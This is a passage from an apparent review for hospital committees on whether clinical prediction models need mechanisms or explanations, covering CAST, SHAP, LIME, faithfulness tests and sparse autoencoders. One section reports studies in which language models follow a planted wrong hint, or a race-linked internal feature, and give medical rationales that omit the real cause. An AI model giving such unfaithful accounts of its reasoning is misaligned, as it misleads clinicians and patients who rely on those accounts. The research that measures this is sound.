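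London wants developers to do more than report a high AUROC. They should validate a model for one specific task on several data sets, then compare it with usual care in trials that measure outcomes patients care about. Under his proposal, regulators would list a model's approved uses, as they do for a drug, and discourage other uses. A committee that applied his standard strictly would reject many models that perform well on past records.

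### A failed mechanism: the CAST trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. In the 1980s, doctors knew that patients with frequent extra beats were more likely to die, often suddenly, from a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. They reasoned that the extra beats could trigger this rhythm, so suppressing them with a drug should prevent deaths. Several drugs did suppress the beats, and doctors prescribed them widely.

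The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested the reasoning. Its researchers first gave each patient a drug to check that it reduced the extra beats. They then randomly assigned the patients in whom it had worked to continue with the drug or to take a placebo. The final report on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, appeared in 1991 and gave these results after an average of ten months:

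| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. Most of the extra deaths came from the abnormal heart rhythms that the drugs were supposed to prevent. One paper that Blackman and Veerapen review uses this case to show that results can be "entirely contrary to mechanistic expectations".

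Much of the original reasoning was sound. Extra beats were associated with a higher risk of death, and the drugs suppressed them. But the drugs could also provoke dangerous rhythms in a damaged heart, a risk that the reasoning omitted or underweighted. CAST therefore supports London's distrust of untested mechanisms, but it is equally a warning about associations. A model could have correctly used extra beats to predict death both before and after the trial, but a doctor who made them a target for treatment would have killed patients.

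### Reliability as a reason to believe a model

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, draw on the philosophy of computer simulation to reach a position close to London's. They first argue that adding an explanation to an opaque model only moves the problem. Suppose that model A classifies skin cancers and a second program, P, reports that A relied on the size, shape and colour of the mole. The doctor now has to trust that P describes A correctly, but P may be misleading, and she cannot inspect it either. This is a good argument against trusting an explanation merely because it looks convincing. It has less force against a model simple enough to read directly, because such a model doesn't need P.

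They propose "computational reliabilism" instead. On this view, a person is justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it, and the evidence of reliability can come from outside the model. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, lists their four sources of such evidence:

- verification and validation, which check that the program was built correctly and that its outputs match the world
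- robustness analysis, which checks whether results survive changes in inputs or assumptions
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge.

A committee could ask a vendor for something under each of these headings. Grote objects that the conditions are too vague to settle how much is enough, so the committee would have to decide that itself. He notes that their formal definition requires only that a reliable model be more likely to be correct than an unreliable one. If the hospital's previous model was poor, a slightly better one would meet the definition.

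Durán and Jongsma argue that a model's reliability gives a doctor grounds to believe its output but does not determine what she should do about it. A reliable model might give an 80-year-old man a 70 percent chance of surviving an operation. Whether he should have the operation depends on how he would fare without it and on what he wants from the time he has left, so he and his doctor still have to deliberate.

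### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Doctors don't have an established mechanism for lithium, but trials have shown what happens when they prescribe it. A typical prediction model has neither a known mechanism nor trial evidence, because its developers have only compared its predictions with past records. Most prediction models have never had a comparable trial, which would randomly assign some wards to use the model and others to carry on as before, then count deaths in each group.

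An accurate prediction helps only if someone acts on it well. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) borrow London's phrase to argue against him that preferring accuracy across the board may also be a "lethal prejudice". Clinicians may ignore or misuse a model they cannot understand, so a less accurate model that they understand could do patients more good. Hatherley and colleagues present this as a possibility and do not measure how often it happens. The trials against usual care that London demands would address their objection, because such trials measure the combined effect of the model and its users. Both sides therefore have reason to want this evidence, but the committee usually has to decide without it.

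Grote also contrasts how well drug trial results and models transfer to new settings. Researchers often apply a drug trial's results to ordinary practice if the trial included the relevant kinds of patients, but a model's performance can drop in another hospital in the same city. In his example, a model for detecting diabetic eye disease had outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand produced many images that it could not grade. He also describes models that seemed to diagnose covid-19 accurately from chest X-rays, though many of them relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders.

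Mechanisms matter here because if nobody knows why an association holds, nobody can say in advance where it will stop holding, and a hospital has to check for itself. The lithium comparison obscures this. People expect a drug to work in the next town partly because bodies there work in much the same way, but there is no similar reason to expect the hospital there to order tests at the same hours or label its X-rays in the same style.

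The practical answer to the worry about transfer is to test the model on the hospital's own patients. The worry does not make an explanation necessary, though one can also help find out what went wrong if the model fails. Blackman and Veerapen reply that poor transfer is a fault of the algorithm and its training data, which a committee can detect if the developers are open about how they built and tested the model. Grote himself accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new places, and a sensible-looking explanation can still accompany a wrong prediction.

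### Justifying a decision to a patient

A doctor who recommends surgery because of a model's output may have to tell her patient why. Grote objects that London's view leaves clinicians little to do but defer to the model, which makes it hard for patients to share in the decision. Blackman and Veerapen answer that informed consent does not depend on knowing a mechanism. By one estimate they cite, up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms, and about half of the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion alone.

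One paper in Blackman and Veerapen's review objects that the comparison is too favorable to the model. A doctor who prescribes lithium without knowing how it works still knows her own reasons for prescribing it. She might notice that her patient is much older than the people in the trials and decide against prescribing lithium. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can also compare the patient with the people in the model's training data. They are right if the vendor discloses who those people were.

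Disagreement is harder to deal with. If the model reports a high risk and the doctor expects a low one, she cannot tell from the number alone whether it reflects something she missed or a faulty blood result. A list of influential features might help her find the faulty result. But Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how a judgement came about, from a justification, which shows why it is a good one. If software highlights part of a breast scan as the reason for a high risk score, a doctor who disagrees still has little reason to change her mind. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* disagrees with this view, arguing that even approximate explanations can help clinicians justify model-informed decisions. Experiments are needed to find out how clinicians actually respond.

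A patient considering surgery may be helped most by knowing how well the model has predicted outcomes for people like her, and what her risk would be with and without the operation. Comparing those two risks involves a causal claim, which neither the model's accuracy nor an explanation of how it works can establish.

### Grote's three strategies

Grote treats opacity as a problem only when it interferes with some purpose. He compares how well three strategies serve two purposes: making sure that a model works in new settings, and helping clinicians make good decisions with it.

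Explaining an opaque model after training can expose glaring faults, such as reliance on text in an X-ray. However, the usual methods explain one prediction at a time and show little about the model's overall behavior. For images, they show a clinician "where to look but not what to see". London, like Durán and Jongsma, favors reliabilism, which puts the safeguards outside the model, in trials and checks. Grote values this approach but thinks it neglects the clinician who has to work with the output.

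Grote prefers to build models that people can interpret from the start. Some are simple throughout, while others combine a neural network with interpretable parts. His main example is a network that judges breast lesions by comparing their edges with those of typical cases it has learned, much as a radiologist might. Its AUROC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91. He acknowledges that nobody had yet shown that the design reduces diagnostic errors, or how much accuracy it loses compared with an unconstrained network. His preference therefore rests partly on a value judgement that, in medicine, a stable and well-understood model is better than one that performs brilliantly under some conditions and fails badly under others.

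Whether requiring explainability reduces performance on a given task should be measured on the candidate models. Blackman and Veerapen argue that the requirement can never improve the best available performance, because restricting a search over all possible models to the explainable ones can only leave the best result the same or make it worse. The mathematics is correct, but a hospital chooses from a few models trained on limited data, and Shmueli's error formula shows that a more constrained model can predict new cases better when data are limited.

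### Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism as well

Acting on a feature in a model requires a different standard of evidence from trusting the model's predictions. Under the Russo-Williamson thesis, or "duality of evidence", a causal claim in medicine needs both a correlation and a mechanism. Mattioli and Pelillo explain that both are needed because a correlation may exist without any mechanism connecting the correlated variables, and a proposed mechanism may fail when tested.

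The thesis accounts well for the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Before the trial, doctors had a plausible mechanism and a correlation between extra heartbeats and death. They were acting on the claim that taking drugs to suppress these beats correlated with survival, but they had no evidence for it.

Critics, including the philosophers Alex Broadbent and Jeremy Howick, deny that evidence of a mechanism is always necessary. Health authorities concluded in the 1960s that smoking causes lung cancer, decades before biologists could trace how smoke damages particular genes. Proponents of evidence-based medicine, which ranks medical evidence by the type of study it comes from, are also sceptical of mechanistic evidence. According to Grote, they rank randomised trials highest and give little weight to laboratory work on mechanisms because it provides only indirect evidence that a treatment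 works.

Defenders answer with a weaker reading that is easier to support. It requires evidence that some mechanism exists, but not knowledge of its details. In the smoking case, researchers already had such evidence, because they knew that tobacco tar produced tumours in mice. A large, well-run trial can also provide it, since random assignment leaves few other explanations for a difference between the groups.

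How much a committee needs a mechanism depends largely on whether there has been a trial. If a good trial has shown that a treatment works, a detailed mechanism adds little to the case that it works in patients like those studied. If the evidence comes only from health records, an unrecorded confounder could explain the association, and independent evidence of a mechanism makes that less likely. For instance, if a model relies on insulin prescriptions to predict kidney disease, someone should ask how insulin could injure a kidney before anyone changes a prescription.

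### The search for new biology

López-Rubio and Ratti, in *Data Science and Molecular Biology*, argue that the best-performing models are the least suited to revealing how a disease works. Biologists test a mechanistic explanation by intervening, for example by blocking one molecule to see whether the predicted change follows. They have to understand the model to plan such experiments, and if it has too many components, they cannot tell which ones to block. Ratti and López-Rubio (2018), in *Mechanistic Models and the Explanatory Limits of Machine Learning*, argue that the more components a mechanistic model includes, the less it explains. Machine learning tends to predict better with more components, so making a model more predictive tends to make it less explanatory.

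López-Rubio and Ratti looked for a trade-off between predictive performance and mechanistic explanation in 43 publications from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large project that brought machine learning into cancer biology, and concluded that biologists face it. Elsewhere they write that researchers who want the best performance from machine learning "cannot even in principle elaborate fully-fledged mechanistic explanations".

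That conclusion assumes that an explanation must be simple enough for a person to grasp, and they acknowledge that more liberal accounts exist. It also leaves open whether a prediction can start a search that ends in a smaller, testable model. Buijsman (2023), in *Causal scientific explanations from machine learning*, thinks it can. He argues that machine-learning methods built for causal inference can yield causal explanations, given assumptions about which way the causes run. Researchers can also extract a causal diagram from an ordinary predictive model, but he treats such diagrams as a starting point because he expects them to mishandle confounders and colliders often.

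### Evidence for five uses

Whether a use needs a mechanism depends mostly on whether anyone intends to change something. Mattioli and Pelillo similarly argue that a list of a model's influential features may be enough to communicate a risk, but someone who has to justify an intervention needs a counterfactual or mechanistic explanation. According to the editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare*, Pierce and colleagues argue that accuracy is sufficient for day-to-day clinical decisions, and that the best reason to seek causal explanations is to improve future care. But when the decision is which treatment to give, accuracy is sufficient only if it includes accuracy about the treatment's effect.

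Fairness can also require reasons. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that when hospitals use AI to allocate scarce resources, a fair procedure requires the AI to be explainable. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a person who uses an opaque score as one input can still explain the decision and hear an appeal. Their reply works only if that person can, in practice, depart from the score. Either way, a patient who is refused a bed needs to know the grounds for the refusal, which differ from the mechanism of the disease.

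| Use | Is a mechanism needed? | Evidence to ask for | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocating beds | No | To forecast how many beds the hospital will need: accuracy and calibration on its own recent patients. To decide who gets a bed: evidence of who benefits from one, and grounds that a patient can contest. | A forecast assumes that care continues as usual. Choosing between patients changes their care, so a low predicted risk may depend on the bed that the hospital is about to withhold. |
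| Giving a prognosis | No | Calibration in similar patients who receive similar care, rechecked as care changes. | The patient wants to know what is likely to happen. A stable association can answer that even if the feature causes nothing. |
| Choosing a treatment | Usually not, if good trials exist | A randomised trial, or an analysis of records that states its causal assumptions. | The question is what the treatment would change. A mechanism helps in judging whether a trial's result applies to an unusual patient, but CAST shows that it cannot replace the trial. |
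| Advising on a risk factor | Often helpful, especially without a trial | Evidence that changing the factor changes the outcome, ideally from a trial and otherwise from several kinds of study together with evidence of a mechanism. | A factor can predict death without being a useful target, as extra heartbeats did. Nobody can ethically assign people to smoke, so other evidence sometimes has to carry the claim. |
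| Seeking new biology | Yes | Experiments that alter the proposed parts and check whether the predicted changes follow. | The mechanism is what the researchers want to find. The model's associations can suggest where to look, but they cannot confirm what is there. |

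## Interpreting explanations of a trained model

Vendors often deliver a risk score with a chart of the features that raised or lowered it. The method behind the chart is usually SHAP. *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research* (Caterson, Lewin and Williamson, 2024) reviewed 76 studies that applied general-purpose explanation methods to models of health record data, and 63 of them used SHAP. Most of the 76 presented explanations as an aid to causal reasoning. Whether a chart can aid causal reasoning depends on what the method calculates.

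### How SHAP divides a prediction

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to split a team's winnings among players who had earned them jointly. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the gap between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. The method reveals the features one at a time and records how far the expected prediction moves with each. A feature's contribution can depend on what is already known, so the method averages over every possible order. The credit for feature i is:

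φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. The quantity v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known, so the second bracket is how much learning i changes that expectation. The first bracket is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The credits for all the features add up to the patient's prediction minus the average prediction.

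Suppose a model predicts kidney disease from insulin prescriptions alone, although the data also record diabetes. In these invented data, everyone with diabetes takes insulin and nobody else does. The model predicts a risk of 0.30 for the 20% of patients with a prescription and 0.10 for everyone else, so its average prediction is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.14. For a patient with diabetes and a prescription, the SHAP values for the two features must add up to 0.30 − 0.14 = 0.16.

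Two features can be revealed in two orders, each with a weight of one half. The expected prediction is 0.14 when nothing is known, 0.30 when insulin is known, and 0.30 when both are known. When only diabetes is known, the expected prediction can be defined in two ways, which Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* Interventional (or marginal) SHAP sets diabetes to "yes" in the model's input and lets insulin vary as it does in the whole population. This model ignores diabetes, so the expected prediction stays at 0.14. Observational (or conditional) SHAP averages the predictions for patients who have diabetes. They all take insulin, so the expected prediction is 0.30.

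| | Interventional SHAP | Observational SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Expected prediction, only diabetes known | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Credit for insulin | ½(0.30 − 0.14) + ½(0.30 − 0.14) = 0.16 | ½(0.30 − 0.14) + ½(0.30 − 0.30) = 0.08 |
| Credit for diabetes | ½(0.14 − 0.14) + ½(0.30 − 0.30) = 0 | ½(0.30 − 0.14) + ½(0.30 − 0.30) = 0.08 |

Both columns are correct for the same model and the same patient, but neither shows what stopping insulin would do to her kidneys. The "interventional" method changes an entry in the model's input, not the patient's treatment, though readers may think otherwise because it borrows Pearl's do-notation. Changing her insulin entry to "no" would lower her predicted risk to 0.10. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that attributions are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state these assumptions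 and the data satisfy them even more rarely.

Changing the prescription entry lowers the model's prediction by 0.20, so the SHAP value of 0.16 understates this effect. The SHAP value is smaller because it compares the patient with the average patient, and one in five of the patients in that average takes insulin.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right variant of SHAP depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model on 25,535 people from a US health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not in the model, so interventional SHAP assigned it no importance, but observational SHAP assigned it some because it is correlated with features the model used. Someone auditing what a model responds to will therefore usually want the interventional variant. The observational variant can help to show that a model tracks something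 its builders deliberately left out, such as race, through other features.

Chen and colleagues also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and observational SHAP found more of the 40 than interventional SHAP did. Observational SHAP is therefore a reasonable way to choose genes for further experiments, but it does not identify causes. In the insulin example, it assigns 0.08 to both the cause and its stand-in.

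Interventional SHAP also has a fault when features are correlated, because it evaluates the model on combinations that no patient has, such as diabetes without insulin in the example. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that the model then has to extrapolate to regions where it had little or no training data. This causes no problem for the toy model because it doesn't use diabetes. A complex model could return almost anything in those regions, and those outputs would still be included in the average.

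### LIME, counterfactual explanations and saliency maps

LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple formula around it. The software creates a few hundred variations of the patient's record and obtains the model's prediction for each. It then fits a weighted sum to those predictions, counting the variations closest to the real record most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. They can differ between runs because the variations are random. The user also chooses how quickly a variation's influence falls off with distance, and a different choice can change the weights. Only one of the studies in Caterson and colleagues' review that used SHAP or LIME reported such settings.

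Kernel SHAP, a common version of SHAP, uses LIME's calculation with a particular weighting of the variations that makes it produce Shapley values. Because the two methods are so closely related, agreement between them is weak evidence that their results are stable, though one study in the review took it as a sign of stability.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would alter the output. For example, a patient's score might have stayed below the alert threshold if her creatinine had been 1.2 instead of 2.0. Such explanations are a good way to locate the model's decision boundary. Despite the name, they do not answer Pearl's counterfactual question, which is what would have happened to the patient if her creatinine had been lower. A drug that lowered the creatinine reading without helping her kidneys would lower the score by the same amount.

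Saliency maps colour the parts of an image, or the entries in a patient's timeline, according to how strongly they affect the model's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline, such as a black image, changes it step by step into the real input, and adds up the gradients along the way to assign each input a credit. The credits sum to the difference between the predictions for the baseline and the real input, so they depend on the baseline. A baseline of zeros makes sense for an image, but in a patient's chart it could represent a patient with no blood pressure.

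Attention maps use attention weights, which many neural networks already compute to control how much one part of the record feeds into the processing of another. A large weight shows where information came from, but not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk. A method by Chefer and colleagues therefore combines the weights with gradients.

### Testing whether explanations are faithful

An explanation can be convincing but wrong about the model. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, distinguish plausibility (how convincing an explanation seems to its user) from faithfulness (how accurately it describes what the model does). A clinician can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but testing faithfulness requires an experiment on the model, usually removing the features the explanation marks as important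 and checking whether the prediction changes.

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on neural networks trained on MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. They trained three kinds of network on each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For about 1,000 patients per task, they measured how far the predicted probability fell when they removed the features marked as relevant, and how far it fell when they removed those marked as irrelevant. The fall should be large in the first case and small in the second. They combined the two measurements into one score and included a random ranking of the features as a control.

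| Method | Combinations in which it beat the random ranking | Combinations in which it beat Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention (Chefer) | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM, a gradient method designed for language models | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT, a faster relative of Integrated Gradients | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
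| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The attention method has only six combinations because one of the three networks has no attention weights. LIME did worse than random highlighting in a third of its tests, which is a reason to doubt LIME charts for models of this type. SHAP always beat random highlighting but was very slow. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 patients in the mortality data would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME. The attention method was about 15 times as fast as Integrated Gradients.

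These results apply to neural networks that read a patient's history over time. Most studies in Caterson and colleagues' review used models built from decision trees, for which a different SHAP algorithm is fast and needs no random sampling. The table also gives the number of wins but not their size. Finally, a record with its most important entries deleted may be unlike anything in the network's training data, so part of the change in output may occur because the record is unfamiliar.

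Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) reduced that last problem in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* by replacing each removed value with the patient's nearest value in time for the same measurement. On five types of network trained on intensive-care records, the average change in prediction was 0.031 to 0.067 for Integrated Gradients, 0.009 to 0.029 for TimeSHAP (a version of SHAP for sequences), and at most 0.007 for random choices. Two studies that removed data in different ways thus both found gradient methods more faithful than SHAP for such networks.

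Yeo and colleagues also measured plausibility, by checking whether each method highlighted the values that a standard intensive-care severity score treats as abnormal. The WinIT method had the best or nearly the best plausibility score on four of the five networks, but it was less faithful than Integrated Gradients on all five. A clinician who chose a method by plausibility would have preferred WinIT, but would have learned less from it about what the networks were using.

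Methods also disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median correlation between two methods' rankings of the features for the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They attribute much of this to differences in what the methods compute, like the difference between the two columns of the insulin table, so it is often impossible to say which method is right without knowing what the explanation is for. They also describe manipulations that can produce almost any attribution map while barely changing the prediction, so a committee should not treat a vendor's own plots as independent evidence.

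### The 2021 objections and the search for faults

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current explanation methods cannot reassure a clinician about an individual decision. If a heat map highlights part of a lung, she still doesn't know whether the model responded to the density of the tissue, the outline of the heart or a flaw in the image. She is likely to assume that the model used the feature she would have looked for. They recommended thorough validation as a more direct route to safety.

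In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen shared Durán and Jongsma's worry about explaining one algorithm with a second algorithm fitted to the first one's outputs. They warned that this can give users a false sense of understanding. They did not object to models that people can read directly, and they wanted regulators to focus on evidence of safety and effectiveness, including clinical trials.

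The later tests support Babic and colleagues' concern about LIME on the networks that Fan and colleagues studied, but they support it less for Integrated Gradients, which gave real information about the model in every test. Ghassemi and colleagues' objection holds even if a map is perfectly faithful, because the clinician still has to guess how the model used the highlighted region.

Developers are in a better position than the clinician to use explanations because they can look at them for thousands of patients and run an experiment when something looks odd. Ghassemi and colleagues themselves accepted explanations as a tool for troubleshooting and audit.

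The covid-19 X-ray models that relied on printed text and image edges are an example. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks similar to those others were publishing at the time. The networks performed almost perfectly on new images from the same sources but much worse on images from elsewhere. In the public data, images with and without covid-19 often came from different places, so anything that identified the source also predicted the diagnosis.

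Saliency maps highlighted the printed markers and the borders of the images. The researchers also trained a second network to alter X-rays until the classifier labelled them positive or negative, and then examined the changes. They also edited images by hand, for example by swapping the printed markers between X-rays, and the classifier's output shifted. These edits confirmed what the saliency maps and the altered X-rays had suggested about why the classifiers failed the external test.

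CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* gives a similar example from brain scans. A tool called ReX looks for a part of the image that is sufficient for the model's classification. For some scans of patients with a tumour, that part was the eyeball. The model classified these scans correctly, but its classification should not depend on the eyeball.

Explanations can also reveal leakage, where the training data contain information that gives away the outcome. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (Cho, Sutari et al., 2026) describes a language model trained on clinical notes from 1,956 spine operations to predict which patients would go home the next day. SHAP showed that the model relied heavily on words such as "discharge" and "dc". If a surgeon has already written "likely home tomorrow", a model that repeats that prediction adds little.

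Cho and colleagues masked those words in the training notes, retrained the model and tested both versions on unaltered notes. AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.85, but the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, improved from 0.093 to 0.071. The retrained model identified 57 percent of next-day discharges, down from 68 percent, and 66 percent of its positive predictions were correct, up from 61 percent.

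The SHAP result is persuasive evidence that the first model used these words. The benefit of masking them is less certain, because masking an equal number of random words might also have made the model more cautious, and the researchers did not test this. Their procedure could mask only words on a list of discharge terms, so it could not remove a cue that nobody had anticipated.

The researchers' selection of notes may have left such a cue. They describe the input as notes from the day of surgery, but for patients who stayed longer, their stated rule excludes only notes from the day before discharge onwards. If notes from the second or third day after surgery were included, their existence alone would show that the patient had not gone home on the first day. A reviewer would find this by reading how the researchers built the data set, but probably not from a SHAP plot.

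### Whether a language model's rationale reflects its answer

A language model can explain its answer in sentences, which may be easier to follow than a bar chart. But the model generates these sentences as it generates any other text, and they may not describe the computation that produced the answer. Researchers can test an explanation without examining the model's internals by changing the question and checking whether the answer changes as the explanation implies.

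*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models of 2025, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model had to answer in up to five steps and quote the words in the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10 percent of these removals changed the answer.

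That figure may understate how much the steps influence the answer. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a doctor who used one clue might have given the same answer without it. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on the steps' influence.

They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, and take this as a likely sign of unfaithful reasoning. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they calculated the first rate only on questions the model had initially got wrong, of which ChatGPT had just eight, and the second only on those it had got right. Overall, removals slightly lowered the accuracy of all three models.

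Their experiment with hints is harder to dismiss. They added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT chose that option 74 percent of the time, Claude 80 percent and Gemini 85 percent. Claude mentioned the hint in its explanations in about half of these trials, and ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. The explanations usually gave medical reasons for an answer that the hint had produced. In a hospital, a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter might act as the same kind of hint.

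*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a removal test on six mostly smaller models with 150 exam questions. Removing a clinical concept that the model had cited changed its answer 23.3 percent of the time. The rate was 21 percent when the original answer was correct and 40 percent when it was wrong, which the paper interprets as a sign that correct answers often come from shortcuts. A simpler possibility is that an unsure model changes its answer whenever it is asked again, and removal did change answers more often on questions that the models answered inconsistently. Some of the 23.3 percent may therefore be noise, and a low rate on an easy question may only mean that the question contained plenty of clues.

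Newer models may describe their reasoning more faithfully. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than others, although that work used only one kind of hint and no clinical tasks. Clinical evidence on faithfulness is scarce. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, names Afolabi and colleagues' study as the closest thing to a clinical test of faithfulness. The review found no clinical work that compared a model's internal processing with its stated reasoning.

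Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, had come close to making that comparison. They used sparse autoencoders, the main tool in recent mechanistic interpretability. A neural network represents its input as a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers label an entry by looking at the text that activates it most strongly.

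In two of Google's Gemma-2 models, Ahsan and Wallace found an entry that responded to mentions of Black patients and also to cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds. They raised this entry while the models read 500 summaries of hospital stays and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of patients judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Raising an entry associated with white patients changed that share by at most 9 points.

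None of the models' written reasoning mentioned race. One sample rationale cited stress, anxiety and medication instead. The entry also responds to incarceration and violence, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of race. It is still strong evidence against these rationales, because the researchers themselves made the change that altered the answers, and the rationales did not mention it.

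### What researchers have found inside medical models

Sparse autoencoders also work on models trained directly on health records. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) applied them to a model that generates patients' future medical events. In the early layers, many dictionary entries responded to a single code, such as one test result. Deeper in the network, an entry typically responded to about 30 codes. One of these entries combined high troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, with a raised white cell count. Another combined three types of drug that intensive-care staff use to sedate patients on ventilators.

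These labels are easy to read, but the entries behind them were unstable. Only 21 percent reappeared when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from different random starting points. The dictionary also lost information. Predictions of death from the first 48 hours of MIMIC-IV intensive-care records had an AUROC of 0.836 with the dictionary entries, compared with 0.914 with the network's original numbers and 0.864 with a simple count of the codes in the record. On a second intensive-care database, the loss in AUROC was only 0.009. Sainsbury and colleagues advise readers to treat individual entries as illustrations.

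Yeo and colleagues designed an autoencoder for clinical timelines. Each of its entries covers a few measurements over a limited period, and it was the most faithful method on four of their five networks. Four clinicians rated a sample of its labels between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5 on average, and retraining reproduced the entries fairly well. But a language model had written the labels, and removing them eliminated most of the explanations' advantage in readers' ratings. Yeo and colleagues warn that a language model can write a fluent clinical explanation from almost any material, so fluency is no evidence that the explanation reflects the network.

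Studies of medical image models have yielded similar results. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) extracted units from a chest X-ray model that were more interpretable than the model's original units. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) found entries that correspond to anatomy in models trained on unlabeled images.

Finding a harmful association does not mean that anyone can remove it safely. Ahsan and Wallace asked a model to invent patients who abuse cocaine, and 88 percent of them were Black. Switching off the entry they had found reduced this share to 46 percent, while instructing the model to avoid stereotypes reduced it to 64 percent. Switching off the entry was much less successful on realistic tasks with patients' notes.

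Better tools may eventually explain a medical network completely, but that would not explain the disease. The toy insulin model is fully transparent, yet nobody could learn from it whether insulin harms kidneys, protects them or has no effect on them.

### What a reviewer may write after reading a SHAP plot

A SHAP plot for one patient usually shows a bar for each feature, pointing right if the feature raised the prediction and left if it lowered it. A summary plot ranks features by the average size of their bars over many patients. Before quoting either plot, the reviewer should record which variant of SHAP the vendor used, which patients the average was calculated from, and what the units are. Many plots use log-odds, so a value of 0.16 does not mean 16 percentage points.

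The examples below assume an interventional plot, in units of probability, for the patient who takes insulin.

| The reviewer may write | The reviewer may not write | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The prescription accounts for the 16 points by which the model's estimate exceeds the average." | "Insulin raised her risk of kidney disease by 16 points." | The plot describes the model's estimate. Insulin may only be standing in for diabetes, as in the simulated kidney patients. |
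| "The model put her risk at 30 percent, compared with an average of 14 percent." | "Without the prescription, the model would have said 14 percent." | It would have said 10 percent. Someone has to change the entry and run the model again to find that out. |
| "Diabetes received no credit in this plot." | "Diabetes does not matter for her kidneys." | A cause gets no credit if the model uses something else in its place. |
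| "Insulin had the largest average contribution among the patients in the summary plot." | "Insulin is the most important risk factor for kidney disease." | The ranking depends on the model, on the other recorded features and on which patients the vendor included. |
| "We saw no implausible feature among the ten largest." | "The model does not rely on shortcuts." | A plausible feature can carry a shortcut, as a test result does when it mainly shows that a doctor was worried. |
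| "We recommend finding out why the model relies on insulin prescriptions." | "We recommend reviewing her insulin to reduce her risk." | A change of treatment needs evidence about the treatment's effect, and the plot contains none. |

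## Choosing a model whose workings can be read

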